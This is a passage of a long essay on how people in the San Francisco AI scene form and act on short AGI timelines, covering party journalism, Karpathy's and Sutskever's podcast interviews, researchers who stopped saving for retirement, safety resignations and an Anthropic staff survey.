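Everyone the reporter spoke to felt that time was short. That is to be expected at a picnic advertised to people who wanted to talk about slowing AI down, so it is weak evidence of opinion in the scene as a whole. The exchange between Gunasekaran and Callender is more informative because it shows that people at such an event can contradict each other and still sit together. However, they disagreed about what to do, not about whether powerful AI was coming.

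That same month, *I went to the ‘existential hope’ gala and left hungry* (Jewell, 2026) described a very different event, apparently held around the summer solstice. A startup incubator called Apollo Innovation Commons charged $333 a ticket and asked guests to wear only white. Before learning the address, they had to take a quiz that matched them with a Greek god. A man played the harp, and there was no alcohol. The incubator operates under a foundation that explores "AI aligned with human flourishing". The foundation is one of a chain of organizations that, by Jewell's account, all lead to AI research.

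Jewell got in free because the event planner needed people to fill seats. The guests included a journalist in painter's trousers and a friend, so not everyone there was an AI researcher in a toga.

### How reporters choose their parties

Scott Alexander parodies magazine coverage of the scene in "Every Magazine Piece On The SF AI Scene", the opening of which appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 434*. A reporter visits a group house and explains to readers that this is "a house where multiple people live in the same house". The host begs the reporter to set out the exact arguments that AI could kill everyone, but the reporter writes about the host's bottled water and half-eaten burrito instead.

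The real articles come close to the parody, even about food and drink. Jewell's title is about leaving hungry, and eleven days later The Irish Times ran a story on the "strange culture" of the AI boom under the headline "Nobody ate, nobody drank". What people eat at a party doesn't show whether they are right about AI, and a reader could finish a long feature about the scene without finding any reason for or against short timelines.

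Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and wants readers to take its arguments seriously, so he isn't a neutral critic of the press. But he also makes fun of the parties. In *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, a fictional story on Astral Codex Ten, guests pitch absurd startups and offer one another bonuses for finding engineers, and a man looking for spiritual guidance has to be told that Situational Awareness is an investment firm. The main joke is that almost every conversation turns into recruitment, which is close to what Valentine noticed in Berkeley.

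The larger problem with press accounts is that reporters tend to pick unusual events over ordinary ones, such as six engineers playing a board game. A writer for Vice, for example, was at home in New York when a friend texted an invitation to a private party welcoming Nick Land, a reclusive philosopher, to San Francisco. The two flew out the next morning and found a mansion with bouncers at the door and a Cybertruck outside.

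Some invented figures show how much this could mislead readers. Suppose the scene holds 1,000 parties a year and ten are bizarre. If reporters write about eight of the bizarre ones and two of the others, 80% of the parties readers hear about will be bizarre, compared with 1% of all parties.

Reporters also get simple facts wrong or copy them from one another. Daily Journal values the AGI House mansion at $58 million. *Inside look into AGI House*, the Ben's Bites newsletter's summary of a magazine feature, values it at $68 million and places it in both Hillsborough and Cerebral Valley, which is in San Francisco. It also calls Yu the founder, which Nixon disputes in court.

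Even accurate reports of parties would leave out most of the people who build AI. The frontier labs employ thousands of people, and many of them presumably go home after work to families who would rather not talk about AI. "Worthy Successor" had about 100 guests, not all of them from labs, and the picnic had a couple of dozen.

Besides going to the parties, Sun has tried to reach some of the others by interviewing researchers from the frontier labs, both friends and strangers, for an hour each and off the record. She asks what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and that they didn't expect many jobs to be left. She chose the researchers herself, and a bleak view of the job market isn't the same as a short timeline for AGI. But if people with very different politics, interviewed one at a time, expect such rapid change,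 the expectation probably doesn't depend on the parties.

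## Podcasts and X, and the reaction to Andrej Karpathy's longer timeline

People who skip the parties can still learn what lab researchers expect, because many of those researchers give long podcast interviews and post on X. Often a researcher mentions a forecast on a podcast, listeners post the most surprising sentence on X, bloggers argue over the details, and a news site reports the dispute. In October 2025 this happened in about a week with a forecast by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy expected AGI later than much of his audience did, so the reaction is a rough test of whether the scene punishes doubt.

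### Patel's podcast

Karpathy gave his forecast to Dwarkesh Patel, who had over a million YouTube followers at the time, according to *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025). Patel's interviews can run for more than two hours, and he publishes transcripts, so anyone can check a quotation.

His guests often know things that outsiders don't. In September 2026, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he brought together John Schulman, who also co-founded OpenAI, and two other researchers to hear "what's actually happening at the frontier". He chose people from what he called "the openish companies", presumably because their employers let them say more. Listeners therefore hear most from the researchers who are freest to talk, who may not have the most important results.

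Patel has also publicly changed his mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He still thinks it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He called this forecast "a wild claim" and devoted an episode to his readers' objections. The first came from a commenter named Jim, who guessed that Patel didn't have a real job and said that he himself used AI at work every day and saw no sign of it.

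Three days later Patel released the conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. He had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he thought they would. In the notes to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast, had already advertised an October panel in San Francisco with both men. Regular listeners hear real disagreement, but often from the same few people.

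Smaller podcasts serve an audience closer to the labs. One is *Members of Technical Staff*, named after the job title that OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers. In its episode *SF Factions You Should Know About, with Kylie Robison and Noah Smith*, the host and guests discuss parties, and one of them remarks that "everybody's known by their Twitter names". The host jokes that roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large following on X, is basically the company's communications lead. Many people do learn what OpenAI's staff are thinking from accounts like roon's before they read a press release.

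### Newton's return to X

Casey Newton, the journalist who wrote about the comforts of AI skepticism, stopped posting on X in about 2023 to protest Elon Musk's ownership. On October 6, 2026, after a weekend at The Curve, he announced in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) that he was going back, though he didn't think X had improved. *Watching X* (Reece, 2026) quotes his explanation that people who work on AI products and policy refuse to leave "no matter how bad it gets". He expected the next year to be decisive for AI policy and felt that staying away put him at a serious disadvantage.

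Bode (2026), in *Casey Newton And John Gruber Slink Back*, rejects this explanation. He thinks Newton wants more engagement and an audience of AI enthusiasts who already agree with him. Both explanations still imply that the AI crowd is on X. Newton's decision to return is good evidence of this because he expected to dislike being there, comparing it to working inside a portable toilet. Newton also has a personal connection to that crowd, since he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

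Other technology writers returned to X around the same time. Morehead (2026) says in *Returning to X?* that they came back mainly because people discuss AI and technology there. But Siegler (2026) describes the revival in *Twitter is Back. Shhh… Magic Dance!* as a matter of "vibes", without much of a surge in use. X may therefore have become more important to people who follow AI without becoming much more popular.

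A week after announcing his return, Newton (2026) wrote in *X’s reverse eternal September* that X now feels more like a clubhouse than a town square. "Eternal September" refers to 1993, when newcomers began joining online discussion groups faster than the regulars could teach them the customs. The reverse would mean that casual users have drifted away from X and the regulars remain. Someone who reads mostly the regulars could easily mistake their opinion for everyone's.

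Posts can still reach people outside the scene. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post got 159 million views within days. That is hard to reconcile with the 24.1 million reported the same week, but both figures are far larger than the number of people in the scene.

### Hints about unreleased work

Lab employees usually can't publish unreleased results, but they can hint at them. On August 7, 2024, Sam Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in a garden. Reuters had reported the month before that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, so his followers took the photograph as a sign that Strawberry was nearly ready. OpenAI released o1, the model from that project, on September 12.

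Another of Altman's hints created more hype than he wanted. On January 4, 2025, he posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side". He said it might be about how hard it is to know when AI's takeoff has begun, or about whether we live in a simulation. Rumors about what OpenAI had built grew over the next two weeks. On January 20, Altman complained that "twitter hype is out of control again", said that OpenAI had not built AGI and wasn't about to release it, and asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

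The claim in the third case was specific enough to check. In October 2025, the same week as the Karpathy interview, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted his post.

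Weil was wrong, but the correction took only a day or two because he had made a specific claim about what the model had done. Nobody could have refuted Altman's strawberry hint, because if no model had appeared that autumn, he could have said he was only talking about gardening. A vague hint therefore does an employee very little harm when nothing comes of it, while followers remember the hints that came true.

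AI also soon achieved more in mathematics than Weil's mistake suggested it would, and anyone who decided that week to ignore all of OpenAI's boasts would have been badly surprised by 2026.

### Why a date spreads further than a range

In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", but might take longer. A year later John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology podcast TBPN, took this to mean about a decade. That is a fair reading of the number, but Coogan gave little weight to the words "possible" and "may take longer".

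The same thing happened to the AI Futures Project's more careful forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI in November 2026. Its range of 35–65% left open that such AI would probably not arrive before 2028. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reported the range correctly but then said that the group predicts "superintelligence in 2027". Tadepalli had studied the evidence closely enough to write an explainer of METR's report on Anthropic, so a reader in a hurry would probably remember even less of the range.

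A single year is easier to remember than a range, and people can work out from it how long they have to prepare. It is also easier to argue with. A forecast of "between 2028 and 2045" will rarely provoke angry replies, which help posts spread on X. Someone who makes a bold forecast also gets attention immediately, while any embarrassment for being wrong comes years later.

Near dates for AGI get extra attention because they are more alarming, but surprising dates get attention too. By the autumn of 2025, people in San Francisco had heard "2027" many times, so it was news when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was "a decade" away.

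### What Karpathy told Patel

The episode was titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel), but in the opening exchange Karpathy was talking about agents. He had called this "the decade of agents" in response to people in the industry who were calling 2025 the year of agents, because he thought there was "some over-prediction going on". By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern. He said current agents couldn't do such a job because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them, and that fixing these problems would take about a decade.

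Patel asked why it would take ten years rather than one or 50. Karpathy said that he had watched people make predictions about AI for some 15 years and that the problems seemed difficult but solvable. He didn't offer a model or a range, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

Karpathy based his intuition partly on history, telling Patel that the field had repeatedly tried to build complete agents too early. Researchers spent years teaching AI to play video games, which he now considers a misstep. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it failed because nobody had yet built the language models it needed.

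The title is a reasonable summary, but it makes a hunch about agents sound like a firm date for AGI. An AI that could replace an employee would be close to AGI, and Karpathy later used the ten-year figure for AGI himself. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

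### The reaction

Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a prediction-market company, wrote on X that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Roytburg quoted this in Fortune, along with Coogan's post that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". Coogan was partly joking. Mowshowitz quotes the start of that post, where Coogan advises people to sell their AI stocks and buy food, water, shelter and guns, and says even the steam engine is overrated.

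People who disagreed with Karpathy mostly addressed his arguments. Mowshowitz thought a decade was "an eternity" for fixing agents, though less crazy for full AGI. His main objection was that Karpathy expected AI to improve at about the same rate as before, even though AI was already speeding up AI research. METR found a year later that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which supports this objection. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler also said Karpathy had been "just brilliant" on the podcast.

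Others praised him. Willison (2025) linked to the interview in a short post, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and called it "extremely high signal". Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* forecasts, welcomed a position that was neither doomer nor skeptic. None of these people said that Karpathy was coping or didn't understand AI, though there may well have been ruder replies that nobody quoted.

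Karpathy then wrote in a follow-up on X that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with "your neighborhood SF AI house party" or "your twitter timeline", but "still quite optimistic" compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". Roytburg's article replaces the house party with "many public predictions", which loses the joke and the comparison with San Francisco.

Taken literally, the post implies that people at these parties expected AGI in a fifth to a tenth of Karpathy's ten years, or between late 2026 and late 2027. Mowshowitz did the same calculation and concluded that the parties "must be crazy", because the people he followed expected AGI in four to ten years. Among the famous insiders whose dates Roytburg gives, Dario Amodei had spoken of 2026 or 2027, which fits Karpathy's ratio, but Altman's date was 2030, about half as far away as Karpathy's. The post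 is weak evidence of what a typical guest believed, because it is one man's joke about the parties he had been to.

Karpathy also wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that this now counted as the "anti hype" position, and pointed out that a decade might not be enough time to prepare. Karpathy was a skeptic by the scene's standards, but he still expected AGI by about 2035, so the reaction to him can't show how people would have treated someone who thought AGI was impossible or a century away.

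### What happened to Karpathy afterwards

Karpathy soon changed his opinion of agents. He had told Patel that the industry was pretending AI-written code was amazing when "it's slop". Two months later he called agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin, who hosts a podcast at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described this as a complete reversal. By the spring of 2026 Karpathy was describing his work as expressing his will to agents for 16 hours a day, according to Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*.

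Social pressure could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that coding agents improved. Willison (2026) calls November 2025, the month after the interview, the "inflection point when coding agents got really good". Karpathy writes code for a living and would have noticed. He has changed his mind about what agents can do, but he doesn't give a new date for AGI in any of these later remarks.

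Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) called the hire "a major coup" for the company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI*, his job was to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. This work is a step toward recursive self-improvement, though seven months earlier Karpathy had doubted that models could do an intern's job.

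Karpathy's interview didn't prevent Anthropic from later hiring him. But by then he had changed his mind about agents, so the hire doesn't show that the company would have wanted him while he was still calling agents' work slop.

### Sutskever's second interview

On November 25, 2025, about five weeks after Karpathy's episode, Patel released an interview with Ilya Sutskever, who had led the "Feel the AGI" chant. Sutskever opened by marveling "that all of this is real". He then explained why making models bigger might not be enough.

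Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into periods, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). From about 2012 to 2020, researchers made progress mainly by finding new ideas, and from 2020 to 2025 mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. From 2026, he thought, they would need new ideas again, including a way to make models learn as efficiently as people do. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI’s future* (2025) reports that he expected AI with superhuman learning abilities in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

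Like Karpathy, he had to clarify his meaning on X. He wrote that scaling would keep improving models and that progress wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reports. Someone who had heard only that the age of scaling was over might have thought he expected AI to stop improving.

Sutskever's doubts about scaling suited his business. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, far less than OpenAI was spending on computing power, and a small company has a better chance if new ideas matter more than size. That doesn't make him wrong, but his interview is weaker evidence of courage than it would be if he still worked at OpenAI. He also told Patel that he had ideas about how to make models learn better but couldn't discuss them freely, which seems to have been because he was worried about competitors rather than what people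 would think of him.

### Who can afford to doubt

On the scene's favorite podcast, Karpathy and Sutskever both questioned what many people in San Francisco believed, and neither visibly lost anything by it. If people in the scene punished all doubt, these two should have been among the first targets, because their audience was so large.

They could also voice doubt unusually safely, since both had helped found OpenAI and neither had a boss at a frontier lab when he spoke. The timing helped too. Wiblin says many experts had longer timelines in late 2025 than a year earlier, and Mowshowitz noted that even the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved to about 2029.

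Tadepalli's essay is a slightly harder test, because he is much less famous and published it on November 22, 2026, when forecasts were getting shorter. He at first largely confirmed METR's findings but came to think people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He argued that METR had measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that beats experts at everything, because that step may require data from fields where it is hard to collect. METR's report does not cover that step. The essay shows that a careful argument for doubt could still find readers that month, but it doesn't show whether writing it harmed him.

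We can infer little from these cases about a junior researcher who needs a reference from a manager with short timelines. If that researcher predicts on X that AGI will arrive in 2045 and then doesn't get an interview, no journalist will write about it, and the researcher may never learn why. Others may keep quiet to avoid the risk, as some of the people interviewed in Berkeley did about their employers. An outsider who sees famous people disagreeing openly on X could reasonably conclude that everyone is free to do the same.

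## Savings, degrees and children: life decisions made on an AGI forecast

Posting a forecast on X carries little risk, but some people in the scene have changed how they save, study or work because they expect AGI soon. Many of them will be worse off if it comes later than they expect. As with the scene's parties, journalists tend to pick the most striking examples, so the published cases can't show how common such choices are.

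### People who stopped saving

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now MIRI's president, hasn't added to his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, for a decade. He thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He must have stopped contributing in about 2016, long before ChatGPT made such fears common.

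Kokotajlo has been running down his savings too. In an older Business Insider report by Rob Price, he says he has less money each year than the year before. Others in the report had stopped saving for retirement and planned to spend their savings within a few years. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) reprinted a translation of the report in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*.

Elon Musk gives similar advice for the opposite reason. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to create so much abundance that retirement savings won't matter. As the world's richest man, he would risk little by following this advice himself. Gizmodo notes that in the same interview he predicted AGI in 2026 and an AI more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030.

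Forecasts have led people to forgo retirement savings before. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's "extremely generous retirement plan" because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg lived to 92. His fear, which colleagues shared, had some basis, since the world came close to nuclear war in 1962, and if the war had happened there would be no memoir to quote. But he based it partly on secret Air Force estimates that greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles.

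No survey seems to have measured how many people in the scene have changed their savings, studies or family plans. The closest evidence is a reader poll that Business Insider's newsletter ran after Musk's remarks. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that of roughly 200 readers who replied, about 94% would keep saving and 6% would let AI take care of the future. The readers chose whether to answer, and most presumably don't build AI for a living.

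LessWrong's users are closer to the scene. On November 18, 2026, eight days after the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, Annapurna (2026) asked them, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two people to reply favored saving. One, Ustice, was trying to be more careful with money than before, and argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years "still need[s] a plan for the other 20%".

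### When saving pays

Suppose a 30-year-old can either spend $1,000 now or invest it until 65. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the money grows to about $5,500. But it might be worthless by then, because the saver is dead or nobody needs money any more. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected value of saving is (1 − *p*) × $5,500, which is more than $1,000 as long as *p* is below about 82%.

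The calculation assumes a dollar at age 65 is worth as much as a dollar at age 30, and it ignores risk aversion. The table shows how other assumptions change the threshold.

| Assumption | Value at 65 if money still matters | Saving pays unless the chance of worthlessness is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% real return | $5,500 | 82% |
| The same, but the saver values later spending 2% less for each year of waiting | $5,500, which feels like $2,800 | 64% |
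| 5% real return, and an employer matches the contribution | $11,000 | 91% |
| An even chance of a 5% or a 10% real return | $16,800 on average | 94% |

Soares's forecast could favor either saving or spending for a 30-year-old, depending on how the risk changes over the next 35 years. If the total chance of worthlessness were 50%, saving would have an expected value of about $2,750 and would clearly be the better choice. If a 50% risk per decade continued for all 35 years, the total chance would be about 91%, and spending would be better. People who fear superintelligence don't usually expect a steady risk, however. Many expect it to peak around the time superintelligence arrives and fall afterwards if people survive.

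A 30-year-old can save now and spend the money later if AGI looks closer. This flexibility favors saving, although Americans who withdraw money early from a 401(k) usually pay a 10% penalty as well as income tax.

The last row of the table covers the case where AGI makes capital more valuable. If machines could do most work, people who owned them, or shares in the companies that ran them, might earn far more than investors do today. Even at 10% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $28,000 in 35 years. Musk could argue that this money will be of little use when nearly everything is cheap, but it could be all a person has if wages collapse and governments do little to help.

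Ustice argues more simply that savings won't matter if things go badly, so people should plan for the futures in which savings do matter. This leaves out the pleasure of spending the money now, which people would miss if they saved it and died in two years. The omission hardly matters if the chance of disaster is small, but at 90% it can make spending the better choice.

People who expect AGI soon therefore also need a view about what it will do to them and to the value of money before they can decide whether to save.

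### The "permanent underclass"

Many people in San Francisco fear that they will survive AGI but end up poor. According to City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, talk of a "permanent underclass" began there as a kind of inside joke. The phrase describes a huge class of people who have lost their jobs to AI while wealth flows to the owners of capital.

The joke has become a common worry. Jasmine Sun lives among young researchers on million-dollar salaries. In her New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), which a local news site republished, she wrote that most people she knows in the AI industry "think the median person is screwed" and don't know what to do about it.

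The urgency comes from the word "permanent". A person who loses a job today can usually retrain, earn money and buy shares. If AI could also do whatever job they retrained for, they would have no wages to save, and anyone without capital by then might never get any. Someone who believes this would want to become rich before that happens.

Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, told Sun that people feel there will be "not that many opportunities to make money in the future". *AI’s permanent underclass problem*, a blog post that quotes him, also describes tech workers scrambling for lucrative AI jobs even when they have ethical doubts. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may feel that such a job is their last chance to make money, while someone who expected it in 2060 could turn the job down and look for another later.

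Even very well-paid people fear ending up in the underclass. Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate* describes an argument about whether someone earning $500,000 a year in San Francisco is still in it. Anyone on that salary could save more in a few years than most Americans do in a lifetime. Some of the anxiety may be less about future poverty than about living near people whose shares have made them far richer.

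City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* argues, despite its title, that no such class is coming unless panicking governments create one through badly designed welfare programs. It accuses pessimists of elementary economic errors. Economists' standard reply to fears of automation is that machines make some things cheaper, and people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. A believer can answer that AGI could do the new jobs too. Even then, companies might hire people if they lacked the computing power to give every task to AI, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on.

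On LessWrong, StanislavKrym pointed out to Annapurna that people who expect an underclass should try to stay out of it, so their forecast is no reason to save less. Two colleagues at a lab who both expect AGI in 2029 could make opposite decisions, with one spending all their retirement savings and the other working every weekend to save more.

### Jobs, degrees and families

Some people have taken a pay cut because of their forecasts. At the October 2026 picnic between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace that he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year. He took a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, for a third of the pay, or roughly $130,000 a year less. He may also prefer the work.

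Skye Gunasekaran, the researcher who called safety an engineering problem, said she was questioning her plans for a PhD. An American doctorate often takes five or six years, so a student who started in 2027 would finish in 2032 or 2033, later than many people in the scene expect superintelligence. She didn't say she would give up on the PhD. A student can also do useful research long before graduating.

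Elliot Callender, the protester, now crosses the street while cars are still coming. He said saving ten seconds was worth a one in 100 million chance of getting hit, but wouldn't be if he had much more time left. At those odds, the trade breaks even for someone with a billion seconds, or about 32 years, left to live. A person with 55 more years would lose about 17 seconds of expected life to save ten. If his odds are right, crossing makes sense as long as Callender expects to live less than 32 more years, even if he doesn't expect AGI within five. The odds are his own guess, and he leaves out the chance of being injured.

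A more extreme case in Price's report is "Henry" (a pseudonym), an AI safety researcher at a small Bay Area lab who thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to threaten humanity's survival. He had vowed not to date so he could concentrate on preventing this, and he gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He also planned to build a shelter against engineered germs for less than $10,000, with a pressurized tent, stacks of air filters and three years of food. According to 不懂经, he later decided to buy land in California for a more permanent shelter, and the entrepreneur Ulrik Horn was selling ready-made ones for $39,000.

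Henry was spending money on a shelter to survive the disaster, while Soares sees little point in saving for the time after it. They may disagree more about how AI would kill people than about when. A filter that can stop a virus would be little use against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone.

There is less evidence about children. The summary that accompanies Price's article lists someone freezing a lot of eggs alongside hard drugs and wild parties as examples of living more recklessly. Freezing eggs seems more like the cautious choice, because it lets a woman wait a few years to see what happens before deciding whether to have a child.

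### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up money and a job at one of the world's most sought-after employers when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he left because he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

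Leaving when he did cost Coxon his shares in Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they can keep any of their shares. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If he had only wanted attention, he could have waited eight weeks, collected the shares and then posted the same warning, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. Axios adds that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably left with their stock.

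Fortune (2026) praised Coxon for "putting his money where his mouth is" and said that giving up the shares protected him from the charge of profiting. That is true of the Anthropic shares, but he still has equity in OpenAI, so critics could accuse him of hyping that company. They would have to explain why he asked researchers at both companies to consider demanding different conditions, which could slow the work that gives OpenAI's shares their value.

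His choice is good evidence that he thinks AI is very dangerous, but somewhat weaker evidence about his timeline, because someone who expected superintelligence in 2040 could also refuse to help build it. His post did mention the end of the decade, and he told Wired that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he was worried about what pressure to race would make it do later.

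Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who shared Coxon's fears, were still working at Anthropic. Marks wrote that employees were more concerned the more senior they were. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming whatever they do may decide that staying to work on alignment is the best use of the time left. But staying also lets them keep their salary and shares, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's decision to leave.

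Before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma had also left Anthropic with a warning that year. Sharma, who had led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February with a letter that described a world "in peril". Landymore complained in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter was short on specifics. Without them, it is hard to tell what forecast, if any, led him to resign.

A stranger story circulated in October 2026, that AI researchers had taken up smoking because they expected AI to cure cancer before they could die of it. Nielsen and 不懂经 both repeat it secondhand, and neither names a researcher who did so. Even if it is true, smoking is a poor test of belief, because most of the harm comes decades later and many people smoke without any forecast about AI.

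### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

Living by a forecast is also psychologically hard, especially if what it predicts always seems close but never arrives. In mid-2025 the LessWrong writer Valentine (not the party guest in the Berkeley vignettes) suggested in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today", the community should pause and seriously rethink its focus on doom.

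Valentine compared his proposal to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Investors set the price in advance because they may not think clearly while losing money. He feared that in 2028 people would say that timelines had turned out a little longer but AGI was now just around the corner, and would carry on as before. A friend of his likened this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but repeats.

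Valentine, a community insider, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, in 2012 and left in 2018. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he realized in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In the post he describes burnout, deceit about what projects were for, and people who thought the ends justified the means. He also writes that instead of hopeful plans he now hears things such as doubts about whether it is ethical to have children and the claim that there is "no point in saving for retirement".

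Valentine suggests that some people may carry distress from infancy and express it as terror about the world, which others then echo and amplify. He admits he isn't sure this is happening and that it would be hard to disprove. His explanation also comes close to what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, which is explaining why people hold a belief without first showing that it is wrong, though Valentine says more than once that the danger from AI is real.

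Most of Valentine's critics objected to the year. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with "reasonably short timelines" thought 2032–2037 most likely (he counts anything under about 15 years as short). He estimated that about 80% of the predictions people had registered were consistent with a normal-looking 2028. Valentine conceded that he had failed to engage with those predictions. He had mostly heard people worrying about the next few years, as one would expect if predictions of near dates spread more widely than predictions of distant ones.

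Another commenter, whose median forecast was between 2030 and 2032, said that in 2028 it would still feel as though only a few years were left. That position is consistent, but Valentine had predicted that people would say this. A different critic pointed out that slow progress would be evidence for longer timelines, but not much evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes.

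The commenters also argued about rest. One thought that "sprinting now and chilling in 2028 seems like exactly the wrong policy", because people should save their energy for when AGI is close. He had slowed down himself, largely because of burnout. Another, Ben, said he worked 50 to 70 hours a week and took two to four weeks of vacation a year. He said he would work about as hard if his timelines were five years shorter or 15 years longer, because he was doing what he wanted. Someone who had burned out warned that he used to say the same things. Others asked for better evidence that such hours reduce a person's output, but nobody offered much. Ben's case suggests that people in the scene don't always work long hours because they think AGI is near.

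By late 2026, Valentine's test looked unlikely to apply in its original form, because AI had changed so much in 18 months that few people could say the situation felt basically the same as in mid-2025. In another version of the test, he asked whether 2028 would bring more signs of growing danger than actual disaster. That could easily happen, but it wouldn't settle much, because people would see the same thing whether they were exaggerating the threat or approaching a real one.

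### Reasons to keep believing

When someone makes a large sacrifice because of a forecast, that is good evidence they believed it, and it also gives them a motive to keep believing it. Suppose someone skips $10,000 of retirement saving every year for ten years. At a 5% real return, they end up with about $126,000 less. They can feel that they spent the money wisely as long as they expect AGI soon, but they have to admit to an expensive mistake if they decide it is 30 years away. The money is already spent, so it shouldn't affect their forecast, but it might make them slower to accept evidence for a later date.

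A person who stopped saving can start again next month, but someone who turned down a career or gave up dating for several years can't get that time back. Price mentions a marriage that ended in divorce over disagreements about AI risk.

To separate the two effects, a researcher would need people's forecasts from before and after their choices. Kokotajlo comes closest to providing them, because he publishes his. By the time of Valentine's post he had left OpenAI and co-written *AI 2027*, so he had more reason than almost anyone to defend an early date. Yet he wrote in the comments that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and that it was "really nice, psychologically" to see them lengthen. Moving his median to 2050 would have been a harder test, though, because a one-year shift didn't call any of his choices into question.

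## Surveys comparing lab staff with other researchers and the public

A researcher who gives up shares or a pension because of a forecast shows how strongly they believe it, but a survey is better evidence of how many colleagues agree. In October 2026 Anthropic published a survey that asked its own staff and the American public most of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

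### Who answered and what Anthropic asked

Anthropic polled its own staff from August 9 to 12, and the polling company Morning Consult polled the public from August 11 to 23. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, puts the samples at 1,334 employees from every department and 10,980 adults. The adults belonged to an online panel that anyone can sign up for, so the sample leaves out people who don't use the internet. The researchers weighted the adults' answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but didn't weight the staff's answers.

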